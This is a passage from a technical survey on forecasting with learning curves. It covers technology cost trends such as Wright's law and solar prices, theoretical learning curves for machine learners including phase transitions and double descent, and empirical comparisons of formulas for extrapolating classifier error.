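This forecast can go wrong in two ways. The first is that τ future shocks will accumulate, and since each has variance K², together they contribute τ·K². The second is that the estimate of the drift is itself uncertain. Based on m yearly changes, it has variance K²/m, and multiplying the drift by τ multiplies the variance by τ². Adding the two gives

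expected squared error = K²·(τ + τ²/m).

The table applies this to solar modules (the panels themselves), for which K = 0.15. Each entry is a typical error, one standard deviation in size. A factor of 2 means the true cost is twice or half the forecast.

| Years ahead | Forecast from 5 yearly changes | Forecast from 33 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
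| 20 | 4.5 | 2.3 |

The two sources of error are equal when τ = m, so error in the slope is the larger one when a forecast extends further ahead than the record goes back.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They made every possible forecast up to 20 years ahead, 6,391 in total, using only six years of data for each. The errors grew with the horizon much as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Good and bad years tended to come in runs, which the simple model ignores. A version with correlated shocks matched the errors well at almost every horizon. Farmer and Lafond chose the strength of the correlation to match the size of the errors, however, so the close match is weaker evidence for the model. When they estimated the correlation directly from the cost data, it was much lower, and the model fitted the errors poorly. Still, adjusting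 this one number would not have made the model match the growth of the errors over 20 years if the basic pattern had been wrong.

Longer records gave better forecasts, which suggests that the underlying trends were fairly stable. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, so steeper trends were not safer to extrapolate. Beyond about 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although few records were long enough to check this.

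For solar modules, the method forecast a 2030 price of about a fifth of the 2013 level, with a 5% chance that the price would be no lower than in 2013.

### Technologies that did not get cheaper

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil, refined sugar and nuclear electricity. They based this selection on each technology's full record, including the years that the forecasts were supposed to predict. A real forecaster with six years of data doesn't know whether a technology's costs will clearly fall. The measured errors therefore apply to technologies that did improve, and are probably too small for a new technology that might not.

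The costs of nuclear and solar power have moved in opposite directions. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, around the time that solar cells were first put to practical use, on a satellite. By 2013 the price of solar modules had fallen by a factor of about 2,330, while the cost of electricity from new US nuclear plants had generally doubled or tripled. For several decades, forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three.

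These forecasts were mostly expert judgements, so they are not direct evidence against extrapolation. A trend fitted to costs after they had begun to climb would at least have pointed in the right direction. Forecasters went wrong if they assumed that a new technology must get cheaper as companies build more of it. The product also changed. Farmer and Lafond note that making electricity cleaner and safer costs money, so a kilowatt-hour from a later plant is not quite the same product as one from an early plant.

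### Effort or time

Lafond and colleagues repeated the backtest for Wright's law on 51 technologies. In their version of the law, the yearly change in log cost is an exponent times the yearly change in log cumulative output, plus a shock. Wright's law predicted costs only slightly better than the generalised Moore's law, even though they gave it the actual future output, which a real forecaster would have to guess.

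Devendra Sahal had explained in 1979 why the two laws are so hard to separate. Suppose cumulative output n grows as e^(rt) and cost falls as e^(−st), where t is time. Then t = log(n)/r, using natural logarithms, and substituting this into the formula for cost gives

cost ∝ n^(−s/r).

This is Wright's law with exponent s/r, derived without assuming that output affects cost. For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues estimate that cost falls at a rate of s = 0.121 a year and cumulative output grows at r = 0.318 a year. The ratio is 0.38, so cost falls 23% with each doubling of cumulative output. Lafond's and Nagy's teams both found that the exponent is close to s/r for most of the technologies they studied.

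Fluctuations in output make it only slightly easier to tell the laws apart, even though only Wright's law predicts that costs will respond to them. Cumulative output is a sum over many years, which smooths out the fluctuations. When output grows by about 10% a year, the growth rate of cumulative output should vary less than a quarter as much as that of output.

The two laws give different forecasts when growth changes. If the growth rate r for solar modules halved for ten years, Moore's law would still predict a price of 30% of the starting level, while Wright's law would predict 55%. The difference also matters for policy, because a government that subsidises solar panels to make them cheaper is assuming that higher output lowers costs. Lower costs may also raise output, since cheaper panels sell better, and some improvements would come with time anyway. Charts of AI progress against release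 dates have the same ambiguity.

US production during the Second World War was close to an experiment. Military need determined how much the country produced, so low prices were not the main reason for high output. Production also rose steeply and then fell, which broke the usual link between cumulative output and time. Lafond and colleagues studied 152 monthly records of labour productivity, cost changes for more than 500 military products, and indices of contract prices. They attribute roughly half of the fall in costs to cumulative output and half to a time trend common to all products.

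This is good evidence that output matters, but the result is an average over widely differing products. The study also cannot separate workers' learning from research or anything else that grew along with production. If the even split holds in peacetime, then when output growth slows, forecasts based on time alone will be too optimistic and forecasts based on output alone will be too pessimistic.

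### Solar and wind in 2026

Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) report in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* that forecasts of renewable costs made with these methods have typically stayed within their 95% intervals. That test is fairly easy to pass when the intervals are wide. In the 2013 forecast for solar modules, the interval for 2030 extended roughly a factor of eight above and below the central forecast. Large models of the economy and climate, the rival approach, did worse. They used to overestimate future renewable costs substantially, and about 85% of their recent scenarios for solar investment costs in 2040 are still above the trend-based median.

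Baumgärtner and Farmer also split the costs into parts, much as Asher did for airframes. Solar modules and the other costs of building a solar plant have both fallen by about 12% a year. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper a year, but the other costs of building a wind farm, including installation, have not fallen in almost three decades. A likely reason is that bigger turbines produce cheaper power but are harder to install.

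If these trends continue, the cost of wind power will be about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and will approach a floor of about $35. A simple learning curve fitted to the total cost of wind would miss this floor. When Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast the most recent years from the earlier data, their results were statistically consistent with what had happened. They did not backtest their global forecasts because two short series would make such a test meaningless. Instead, they relied on the earlier tests with other technologies.

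Baumgärtner and Farmer expect solar power to cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if its cost keeps falling at the same yearly rate. But at current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so their expansion has to slow before then. Under Wright's law, plausible scenarios for that slowdown raise the 2050 cost to $12–15. They consider it an open question whether Wright's law or a constant yearly decline forecasts better.

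## Theories of machine learning curves, 1965 to 2026

Wright had to find his formula in factory records, but mathematicians can often derive a learning machine's curve because they can specify both the learner and its task exactly. Viering and Loog date this work back to at least a 1965 paper by the information theorist Thomas Cover. Different assumptions lead to different curves, including some that are smooth until they suddenly break.

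### Why a bound is not a curve

The best-known results in learning theory are worst-case guarantees, which Vladimir Vapnik, Alexey Chervonenkis and Leslie Valiant developed in the 1970s and 1980s. They depend on the VC dimension V, the largest number of cases that the learner's candidate rules can label in every possible way. If one of the rules is perfect, the best achievable worst-case error after n training examples is about V/n, up to a constant factor. If none is perfect, the usual bound on the excess error over the best rule falls only as 1/√n.

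The worst-case bound V/n looks like a power law with exponent 1, but a learner's error may never follow it. The worst case is the hardest problem at each n, and that problem may change as n grows. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) describes the bound as the upper envelope of many learning curves.

Suppose a learner has only one situation left to master. It turns up with probability p, and the learner gets it wrong until it has seen it once. The expected error after n examples is

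error = p·(1 − p)^n,

which is an exponential curve. The worst p for a given n is 1/(n + 1), which makes the error about 0.37/n. At n = 100, the worst-case error is 0.37%, from a problem with p of about 1%. At n = 1,000 it is 0.037%, ten times lower, but now the worst problem has p of about 0.1%. On the first problem, the error has fallen by a factor of about 7,700. Every learner in this example follows an exponential, yet the envelope is a power law.

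Extrapolating the bound would therefore give a far too pessimistic forecast. A falling bound also doesn't guarantee that more data helps, because the learning curve can rise for a while and still stay below the bound.

### Curves for a fixed problem

In 1967 Cover and Peter Hart gave an early example of a provably exponential curve, using the nearest-neighbour classifier. This classifier gives each new case the label of the most similar training example. If two equally common classes are far enough apart, it makes a mistake only when all n training examples come from the wrong class. The probability of that is 2^(−n), so ten examples reduce the error rate to about 0.1%.

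The curve changes when the classes overlap. In 1970 D. Peterson analysed the same classifier for inputs x spread evenly between 0 and 1, where a case belongs to the first class with probability x. The error is

1/3 + (3n + 5) / (2(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)).

The error above the 33% floor shrinks roughly as 1.5/n². The best possible classifier for this problem would have a 25% error, so part of the floor comes from the method. A forecaster could estimate that floor perfectly and still be wrong about what a different method would achieve.

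In the early 1990s Shun-ichi Amari derived a more general curve for cross-entropy loss. Suppose that a model has d parameters, that some setting of them is exactly right, and that the labels contain no noise. The learner picks at random among all settings that fit its examples. If Z(n) is the share of settings that fit the first n examples, the expected loss on the next one is the average of log Z(n) − log Z(n + 1). The examples typically narrow each parameter to a range proportional to 1/n, so Z(n) shrinks as n^(−d), and

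expected loss ≈ d·log(n + 1) − d·log(n) ≈ d/n.

With noisy labels, n examples narrow each parameter only to a range of about 1/√n. Amari and Noboru Murata showed in 1993 that a learner using maximum likelihood or Bayesian prediction then has

expected loss on new cases ≈ H₀ + d/(2n),

where H₀ is the floor. The loss on the training examples is about H₀ − d/(2n). The floor is therefore halfway between the two losses, and a researcher could in principle estimate it without waiting for the curve to flatten. With 1,000 parameters and 100,000 examples, the loss is 0.005 above the floor.

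If no setting of the parameters is exactly right, H₀ becomes the loss of the closest one and d becomes an effective number of parameters. The result also requires far more examples than parameters. Large neural networks often do not meet these conditions, and their measured exponents are mostly well below 1.

Bousquet and colleagues proved that, apart from trivial cases, an optimal learner's error can fall in only three ways when the problem stays fixed and the candidate rules can get the error as close to zero as desired: exponentially, in proportion to 1/n, or arbitrarily slowly. The set of candidate rules determines which one applies.

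With a finite set of M rules, the error falls exponentially with the number of examples, n. If every imperfect rule has an error of at least ε, the chance that any of them fits all n examples by luck is at most M·(1 − ε)^n. With rules of the form "yes if x is at least t", the error falls as 1/n. For these rules, an opponent can forever choose cases for which both answers are still possible, by always picking the middle of the remaining interval. The error falls exponentially only if the opponent must eventually run out of such cases. If the learner has to consider every possible rule, its error still goes to zero, but no rate is guaranteed. For any learner and any rate, however slow, there is a problem on which the error exceeds that rate at infinitely many sample sizes.

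The theorem covers only noise-free problems, and it describes a curve's eventual behavior without giving the number of examples needed to reach it. With a million rules and ε = 0.1%, the exponential guarantee above is uninformative below about 13,800 examples, because the bound on the probability is greater than one.

### A sudden jump to perfect generalization

Around 1990 physicists found a learner whose error drops to zero all at once. It was a version of the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and answers yes or no depending on the sign of the sum. In the physicists' version, all N inputs and all N weights are either +1 or −1. A "teacher" perceptron with hidden weights labels random inputs, and a "student" looks for weights that reproduce the labels. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* (Kinzel,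 1997) describes this setting plainly. N is very large, and the horizontal axis of the learning curve is the number of examples per weight.

Géza Györgyi showed in 1990 that the student's error drops suddenly to zero at about 1.25 examples per weight. Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung reported such a drop for discrete weights in *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (1990), but a gradual 1/n decline for continuously varying weights with a smooth training error. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby developed the theory further in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (1992).

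These results relied on methods from physics that nobody had rigorously justified. Baum and Lyuu (1991), in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, proved that 2.0821 examples per weight are almost certainly enough to rule out every student except a copy of the teacher. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, proved the physicists' formulas, which give the exact threshold as about 1.249.

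The jump happens because, by the time the student finds the teacher's weights, no nearly perfect set of weights still fits all the examples. A student with only 1% of its weights wrong already misclassifies 6.4% of new cases. With 1,000 weights and 1,000 examples, about 3 × 10²³ possible students have exactly ten wrong weights, but each has only about a 2 × 10⁻²⁹ chance of fitting every example, so almost certainly none does. Students with around 15% of their weights wrong are each less likely to fit every example, but there are so many more of them that a huge number do. Further examples rule these students out until only the teacher's weights are left.

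We can use Barbier and colleagues' equations to calculate what an observer would have seen. The table gives a student's error on new cases, where the student is picked at random from those that fit all the examples.

| Examples per weight | Error on new cases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 41% |
| 1.0 | 31% |
| 1.24 | 26% |
| 1.26 | 0% |

Just before the jump, the student still got a quarter of new cases wrong, and its error was falling at an almost constant rate. A straight line through the last two points before the jump would reach zero error at about 2.4 examples per weight, and a power law would never reach it. The training error doesn't help predict the jump either, because the student fits its examples perfectly throughout. Counting the surviving students would reveal the approaching jump, but that would require checking 2^N candidates.

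Even with enough examples, the student needs an algorithm that can find the right weights. The efficient algorithm that Barbier and colleagues analysed succeeds only above about 1.493 examples per weight. Between 1.249 and 1.493, the data determine the answer, but nobody knows whether any efficient method can find it. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) lists four algorithms that work outside a window of roughly 1.0 to 1.5. A method that worked inside the window could reduce the error to zero with no new data.

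Noisy training can also delay the jump. Kinzel describes a limit in which noise and the number of examples combine into a single variable. Perfect generalization becomes the more stable state when this variable reaches 1.69, but a network can stay stuck in the poor state until it reaches 2.08. The stuck network's error at that point is still about 19%, calculated from his formulas.

Barbier and colleagues found an even more abrupt case, in which the teacher answers yes whenever the sum is far enough from zero in either direction. When the cutoff makes both answers equally common, the best possible student does no better than guessing until it has one example per weight, and then it becomes perfect. Their algorithm does no better than guessing up to 1.36 examples per weight and becomes perfect only at about 1.566. Jumps also occur in networks with more than one unit. *Mean-field methods and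 algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) reports one at about 1.54 for a network with two hidden units and binary weights, while its efficient algorithm needs about 1.99.

It is unclear how often real tasks produce such jumps. Barbier and colleagues' perceptron improves smoothly when its weights are continuous. Seung et al., in *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks*, confirmed the jumps for discrete weights in simulations, but their approximation generally breaks down when no student can match the teacher's rule exactly. Viering and Loog note that sharp transitions should be more gradual in finite networks. The theory therefore shows that a curve that has been smooth so far can still jump, but it gives no estimate of how likely a jump is.

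### The peak near one example per parameter

More data can also make a learner temporarily worse. The classic case is linear regression. When there are fewer examples than adjustable weights, many settings of the weights fit the training data exactly, and the standard method chooses the one with the smallest weights. When the number of examples equals the number of weights, only one setting fits, and it may need enormous weights to reproduce every random error in the data. With more examples than weights, an exact fit is usually impossible and the random errors start to average out.

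If the inputs are independent and follow a standard bell curve, the excess squared error has an exact average. With noise variance σ² and squared length B of the true weight vector, it is

B·(1 − n/d) + σ²·n/(d − n − 1) when n is below d − 1,

σ²·d/(n − d − 1) when n is above d + 1.

The table applies this to 100 weights, with B = 4 and σ² = 1.

| Training examples | Excess squared error |
|---|---|
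| 0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 3.7 |
| 50 | 3.0 |
| 90 | 10.4 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

The learner needs about 134 examples to do as well as it did with 50. Far beyond the peak, the error approaches σ²·d/n, which has the same 1/n form as Amari's result. A curve fitted to the errors at up to 50 examples would miss the peak, and one fitted to the errors between 110 and 200 examples would greatly overestimate the long-run rate of improvement.

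This peak became famous as "double descent" after a 2019 paper by Mikhail Belkin and colleagues, who plotted error against model size instead of sample size. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* that F. Vallet and colleagues had already demonstrated the peak in 1989, using artificial data and plotting error against the number of examples. Manfred Opper and colleagues published a first theory in 1990, and Robert Duin showed similar curves on real data in 2000. Belkin and colleagues then extended the finding to other learners, including two-layer neural networks and random forests.

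Unlike the perceptron's jump, the peak in linear regression is easy to predict because it occurs where n equals d. It can also be avoided, and Vallet and colleagues had already shown that regularization, which penalises large weights, helps. Loog and colleagues note that some classifiers, such as the linear support vector machine, showed no peak in the early studies. In more complicated models, the peak's location is harder to predict. According to Viering and Loog, peaks can appear where n matches the number of inputs, where it matches the number of parameters, or at several points.

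In "dipping", the error falls at first, then rises and, unlike after a peak, never recovers. This happens only when the model cannot represent the right answer and training minimises something other than the error being plotted. Extra data then makes the learner settle more reliably on the wrong solution.

### Rare situations and power laws

None of these theories explains the small exponents of large neural networks very well. Marcus Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) offers an explanation based on rare situations. Its learner simply memorises. It knows the right response to every situation it has met and gets all the others wrong. Let the k-th commonest situation have probability

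p(k) = ζ·k^(−(1+α)),

where α is positive and ζ makes the probabilities add up to one. After n examples, the learner has still not met situation k with probability (1 − p(k))^n, so its expected error is

error = Σ p(k)·(1 − p(k))^n, summed over all k.

By this point the learner has probably met most situations with a probability above 1/n, and few of those far below it. The boundary lies at the rank K where ζ·K^(−(1+α)) = 1/n, which gives K = (ζn)^(1/(1+α)). The error is roughly the total probability of all the situations beyond K, or about ζ·K^(−α)/α. Substituting for K gives

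error ∝ n^(−α/(1+α)).

Novikov proves the same result by replacing the sum with an integral, which also gives the multiplier. For α = 1, the error is about 0.69/√n, or 6.9% after 100 examples and 0.69% after 10,000. Error falls more slowly when rare situations have a heavier tail. With α = 0.1, the exponent is 0.09, and doubling the data removes only 6% of the error.

Because α can be arbitrarily close to zero, this is also a concrete example of Bousquet and colleagues' arbitrarily slow learning. If K situations are all equally common, the same learner's curve is an exponential, (1 − 1/K)^n. Novikov concludes that the shape of a learning curve depends mainly on the environment and only secondarily on the learner.

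A forecaster can therefore rely on the exponent only as far as the mix of situations is stable. If the number of situations is finite, the power law eventually ends. With α = 1 and only 1,000 situations, the curve stays close to a power law until the learner has seen most of the rarest ones, at around 1.6 million examples, and then falls exponentially. Developers can also change the mix. Novikov gives an example with four situations, which occur 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the time. After two training examples in these natural proportions, the learner can handle 57.5% of new cases, against 43.8% if all four are equally common in training. The two curves later cross, and after 20 examples the equal mix is ahead, by 99.7% to 97.6%.

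The weak point of Novikov's model is that its learner only memorises. Novikov acknowledges that it does not generalise or transfer skills between situations. A real network may handle a rare situation because it resembles a common one, and its exponent would then depend on the learner as well as on how often each situation occurs.

### Can the curve reveal its cause?

Novikov also claims that three different mechanisms produce power laws "indistinguishable in shape", so that nobody can infer a learner's inner workings from its curve. The first is the tail of rare situations. The second, familiar from practice curves, is averaging across learners whose errors shrink exponentially at different rates. The third occurs within a single network during training, when its error can be a sum of independent components that each shrink exponentially at their own rate.

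The table compares the first two, using a memorising learner with α = 1 and a group of exponential learners whose average error is (1 + 2.094·n)^(−0.5), chosen to match the memorising learner's error at large n.

| Examples or units of practice | Rare situations | Mixed learning rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 56.8% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 37.1% |
| 10 | 21.1% | 21.3% |
| 100 | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.69% | 0.69% |

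After the first few examples, no realistic experiment could distinguish these curves by shape. Other assumptions also lead to the same exponents. Novikov cites a formula for the best worst-case rate of learning a smooth function of d inputs. For functions with two derivatives, the exponent is 4/(4 + d). With eight inputs it is 1/3, the same as for rare situations with α = 0.5.

But Novikov overstates the match when he writes that the three mechanisms yield the same exponent. The rare-situations model gives an exponent of α/(1+α), which is always below 1, while averaging over learners can produce any positive exponent. An exponent clearly above 1, like the 2 in Peterson's formula, therefore rules out the rare-situations model. The horizontal axes also differ, because the network mechanism describes progress over training steps on a fixed set of examples, whereas the rare-situations model describes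 progress as examples accumulate.

Changing the noise can also distinguish mechanisms. Viering and Loog summarise Peter Sollich and Anason Halees's analysis of Gaussian processes, a method for learning smooth functions. These learners also have components of different strengths. If the strength of the i-th component falls as i^(−2), the approximation gives an exponent of 1/2 once the error is well below the noise level. When there is very little noise, the exponent is 1 before that point. The memorising learner with α = 1 has an exponent of 1/2 even without noise. Sollich and Halees also constructed problems with identical strengths but different learning curves, so knowing every strength would not always be enough to forecast the curve.

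The peak in linear regression is harder for Novikov's unified account to explain. He proves that in his model a learning curve can turn upwards only if the learner forgets or the environment changes. Neither happens in linear regression, where the model is fitted from scratch to each larger training set from the same source. He also derives an error peak that occurs when the learner distinguishes one more situation than there are trials, but he concedes that its mechanism differs from that of double descent.

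The dates and authorship of his sources also weaken his historical argument. He treats the formula's appearance in both the study of human work and the theory of neural networks as independent confirmation, with a time gap that "rules out borrowing". But the source he cites for the derivation from human work is a 2026 article he co-authored, and Hutter's paper appeared in 2021.

A forecaster therefore cannot tell from the curve alone why it is a power law. If rare situations are the cause, errors on common situations should vanish early, and the remaining errors should occur mostly in situations that the training data seldom contain. Collecting examples of those situations would then reduce the error faster than the old trend predicts. If the power law comes from averaging over learners, the same extra data would leave the slowest learners as slow as before.

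## Extrapolating classifier error from small samples, 1993 to 2025

The theory of learning curves soon had a practical use. In the early 1990s, researchers at AT&T's Bell Laboratories were teaching neural networks to read handwritten digits from a database of 60,000 examples. Training one large network on all of them took three weeks. The researchers had far more designs than time to train them, so they wanted to predict from small runs which ones were worth training on the full database.

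### The Bell Labs method

Cortes, Jackel and colleagues warned in *Learning Curves* (1993) that training every candidate classifier on a small sample and keeping the best can select the wrong one, because the ranking can change as the sample grows. In their illustration, the classifier that performs best at 10,000 examples is the wrong choice for any database larger than 15,000.

Their alternative was to extrapolate each candidate's curve, using the training error as well as the test error. They assumed that the two approach the same floor c symmetrically from opposite sides:

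test error = c + a·n^(−b)

training error = c − a·n^(−b)

Adding the two gives 2c, which does not depend on n. Subtracting them gives 2a·n^(−b), a pure power law. On logarithmic axes, the sum is therefore a flat line and the difference is a sloping line, and a researcher can read a, b and c from them. Amari and Murata derived the same symmetry for cross-entropy loss.

Suppose a network has a test error of 5% and a training error of 3% after 2,500 examples, and errors of 4.5% and 3.5% after 10,000. The sum is 8% both times, so the floor is 4%. The difference halves from 2 percentage points to 1 when the data quadruple, so the exponent is 0.5. At 40,000 examples, the difference should be 0.5 percentage points and the test error 4.25%. The two test errors alone would not be enough to make this forecast, because the curve has three unknowns and infinitely many such curves pass through two points.

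Cortes and colleagues first tried the method on a simple linear classifier that had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, a task it could not do perfectly. They fitted the lines to samples of up to 2,560, and the extrapolated curves matched the measured errors closely up to about 15,000 examples.

The more important test compared LeNet, the laboratory's digit-reading network, with a new version that had more feature maps (banks of pattern detectors). The new network was clearly better after 12,000 examples, but the team wanted to know by how much before committing three weeks to it. They fitted a curve to results at three sample sizes and predicted that the new network's test error at 60,000 examples would be less than half that of the old one. They then did the full run, and the measured error agreed well with the forecast.

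This was a genuine forecast, five times beyond the data, and it was accurate, but it covered only one network. The new design was already ahead at 12,000 examples, so the test didn't show that the method could predict a change of ranking, which was the problem Cortes and colleagues had started from.

The method also needs an informative training error. A network large enough to fit all its examples perfectly has a training error of zero, so the sum and the difference are equal and the method can't separate out the floor.

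Cortes and colleagues found that harder tasks had both a higher floor and a smaller exponent, which no theory of the time explained. A forecaster who uses the exponent from an easier task to predict a harder one will therefore tend to be too optimistic. Viering and Loog cite two later studies that also found evidence of a link between floor and exponent, but regard such results as preliminary.

### The contest of formulas

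The Bell Labs team had assumed a power law. Over the next three decades, other researchers compared it with other formulas, mostly on C4.5, a popular program that builds decision trees. A decision tree classifies a case by applying a series of tests to it, each depending on the result of the last.

Frey and Fisher (1999), in *Modeling decision tree performance with the power law*, wanted to project a tree's error at larger sample sizes and judge whether more data would be worth the cost. They found that a power law fitted best on 12 of 14 data sets. But neither their power law nor their exponential included an error floor, which favoured the power law. An exponential without a floor soon falls almost to zero, so it fits badly when error levels off, while a power law with a small exponent can approximate the levelling over a limited range of sample sizes.

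In 2001 Baohua Gu and colleagues extended this work to eight larger data sets and added a second method, logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the inputs and converts it into a probability. They also tested extrapolation, and according to Viering and Loog, a power law with a floor predicted better overall than the other formulas, including several that were more flexible.

A 2005 project by Sameer Singh found instead that a logarithmic curve fit best on three of four data sets. Viering and Loog distrust this result because the fits concentrated on the early part of the curve and the power law again had no floor above zero. A decreasing logarithmic curve also eventually predicts negative error.

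In 2012, Prasanth Kolachina and colleagues compared formulas for learning curves in machine translation, using curves from 30 settings. They measured quality by the BLEU score, which counts overlaps with human translations. They too preferred the power law with a floor, which has three adjustable parameters, although some of the other formulas had four.

Brumen, Rozman and colleagues (2014) posed the largest challenge to the power law in *Best-Fit Learning Curve Model for the C4.5 Algorithm*. They collected 121 data sets, started each curve at 50 examples and added ten at a time until the data ran out. They fitted a straight line, a logarithm, a power law with a floor and an exponential with a floor to each curve. They dropped 35 data sets on which at least one formula failed to describe the curve, often because C4.5 had learned nothing. Of the remaining 86, the exponential fitted best on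 64, the power law on 13, the straight line on six and the logarithm on three. They noted the parallel with Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort's finding that an individual person's learning follows an exponential curve.

The exponential was only slightly more accurate than the power law. Its squared error was 12% lower on average, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 2.5 percentage points instead of 2.6. The individual results also suggest that the exponential did best on short curves. The power law beat it on five of the nine data sets with more than 10,000 examples, but on only 11 of the other 77. On a set of about 20,000 images of letters, the typical miss was 1.6 points for the power law and 2.9 for the exponential. Nine data sets are too few to settle which is better on long curves, but long curves matter most for extrapolation.

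Seven years later the same lead author reached the opposite conclusion. Brumen, Černezel and Bošnjak (2021), in *Overview of Machine Learning Process Modelling*, used up to 130 data sets and added neural networks, support vector machines and naive Bayes, a simple method based on probabilities. They dropped the straight line, increased the sample by 25 examples at a time, kept the class proportions constant and measured errors on a single held-out fifth of the data. The power law fitted best, except on the first quarter of the curve, where it tied with the exponential. They pooled the four methods, so it is unclear whether the power law would have fitted best for decision trees alone.

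The right formula may also depend on the task. Viering and Loog describe an experiment in which neural networks learned four artificial problems. The learning curves were exponential for the problems with binary inputs and followed power laws for those with continuous inputs. This agrees with the theory of Bousquet and colleagues, since binary inputs of a fixed length allow only a finite number of rules.

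### Why the best fit may forecast badly

The 2014 study scored each formula on the same points it was fitted to. An invented example shows how little this reveals about forecasting. Let the true error be

error = 0.05 + n^(−0.5),

and suppose a team has measured it at 100, 300 and 500 examples, getting 15.0%, 10.8% and 9.5%. An exponential with a floor can pass exactly through all three points. Between them it is never more than 0.3 percentage points from the truth, which ordinary sampling noise would hide.

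| Training examples | True error | Fitted exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 300 | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| 500 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 2,000 | 7.2% | 8.9% |
| 10,000 | 6.0% | 8.9% |

The fitted exponential has almost reached its floor of 8.9% by 2,000 examples, while the real error keeps falling towards 5%. A team that relied on this fit would stop collecting data too early. If the true curve were exponential, a fitted power law would instead predict gains that never came.

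The spacing of the measurements also matters. If a team measures error after every ten added examples, up to 20,000, half of its points lie between 10,000 and 20,000. A formula can then score well by fitting that one doubling, even if it fits the seven or so earlier doublings poorly. Spacing the sample sizes by a constant factor gives each doubling the same weight.

A formula with more parameters also fits noise more easily. Viering and Loog therefore recommend splitting the points of a learning curve into a training set and a test set.

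The 2021 study did test prediction, by fitting the formulas to the first quarter, half or three quarters of each curve. But it scored them on the whole curve, including the fitted points, so when three quarters of the curve had been fitted, most of the score still measured fit. The most demanding test was the fourfold extrapolation from the first quarter. In that test, the power law did best on one of the two measures of accuracy, but its mean squared error was not significantly lower than the exponential's.

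### When learning curves cross

Someone choosing between two methods only needs to predict which will do better, not exactly how well each will do. Perlich, Provost and Simonoff (2003), in *Tree Induction vs. Logistic Regression*, examined how often the ranking changes as the sample grows. They collected 36 data sets with between about a thousand and two million examples and trained decision trees and logistic regression on samples of increasing size. They used the same samples for both methods and averaged the results over ten repetitions.

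Viering and Loog count crossing curves on 15 of the 36 data sets. Logistic regression was better on small samples and trees on large ones. Logistic regression has few quantities to estimate, so it gets close to its best accuracy with little data, but it can't represent complicated boundaries between classes however much data it gets. A decision tree can represent almost any boundary but needs many examples to avoid fitting noise.

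Two invented curves show what this does to an early choice:

Rigid method: error = 0.12 + 0.5·n^(−0.5)

Flexible method: error = 0.06 + 2·n^(−0.5)

At 400 examples, the rigid method has a lower error rate than the flexible one, 14.5% against 16%. The curves cross at 625 examples, and by 10,000 the rigid method's error rate is 12.5% and the flexible method's is 8%. A team that chose the rigid method based on the results at 400 examples would therefore make over 50% more errors than necessary at 10,000. Extrapolating both curves would have prevented this, provided the team estimated the two floors well enough.

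Perlich and colleagues add that a crossing can lead even a team that uses all its data to choose the wrong method. Cross-validation, the standard way to compare methods, repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, so it compares the methods at a smaller sample size than the final one. When a tenth of the data is held out each time, this can reverse the order only near the crossing, where the two errors are nearly equal and the wrong choice adds little error. The serious mistakes come from using a small pilot sample to choose a method for a much larger final run.

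Crossing curves also cast doubt on earlier comparisons of methods. Perlich and Provost (2002), in *Tree Induction vs. Logistic Regression for Learning Rankings*, cite a study of 32 data sets in which logistic regression had a 7% lower average error rate than C4.5. Perlich and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the small size of those data sets. In 1996 Ron Kohavi compared trees with naive Bayes on nine data sets. On eight of them, one method led at every sample size, and he concluded that more data would rarely make the curves cross. Those data sets may also have been too small to reach the crossing point.

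Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan later found that the learning curves of naive Bayes and logistic regression crossed on seven of 15 data sets (47%). That rate and the other study's 42% may not be typical of other pairs of methods, because both studies deliberately compared methods with different strengths.

Perlich and colleagues also found that trees tended to do better on large samples when the classes were easy to separate, and logistic regression when the data were noisy. A team that knows how noisy its task is can therefore better guess which method will lead on a large sample, without extrapolating and even before the curves cross.

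### The Learning Curve Database

Most of these studies covered one or two methods or a handful of data sets. Mohr, Viering and colleagues released a far larger collection, the Learning Curve Database, in 2022 and presented it in *LCDB 1.0* (2023). It contains curves for 20 classification methods on nominally 246 data sets. Sample sizes start at 16 and grow by a factor of about 1.4 per step, and each point averages 25 splits of the data into training and test examples.

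Crossings between learning curves were common here too. Methods that combine many decision trees, such as random forests and gradient boosting, often had higher error than another method on small samples but lower error on larger ones. The perceptron rarely improved on another method in this way, and other methods often did so on it.

Mohr and colleagues then compared 16 ways of extrapolating a curve to its largest sample size. One was a baseline that predicts the error will stay at its last measured value. They ranked the 16 on each curve from 1 (best) to 16. The table gives average ranks for six of them, first for fit and then for forecasts made from the first 5%, 20% and 80% of the training data.

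| Formula | Fit to known points | Forecast from 5% | Forecast from 20% | Forecast from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value repeated | 15.6 | 7.3 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Power law, no floor | 11.9 | 9.3 | 10.5 | 11.0 |
| Exponential with floor | 8.6 | 8.2 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| Power law with floor | 7.7 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Shifted power law with floor | 3.3 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| MMF | 2.6 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 5.6 |

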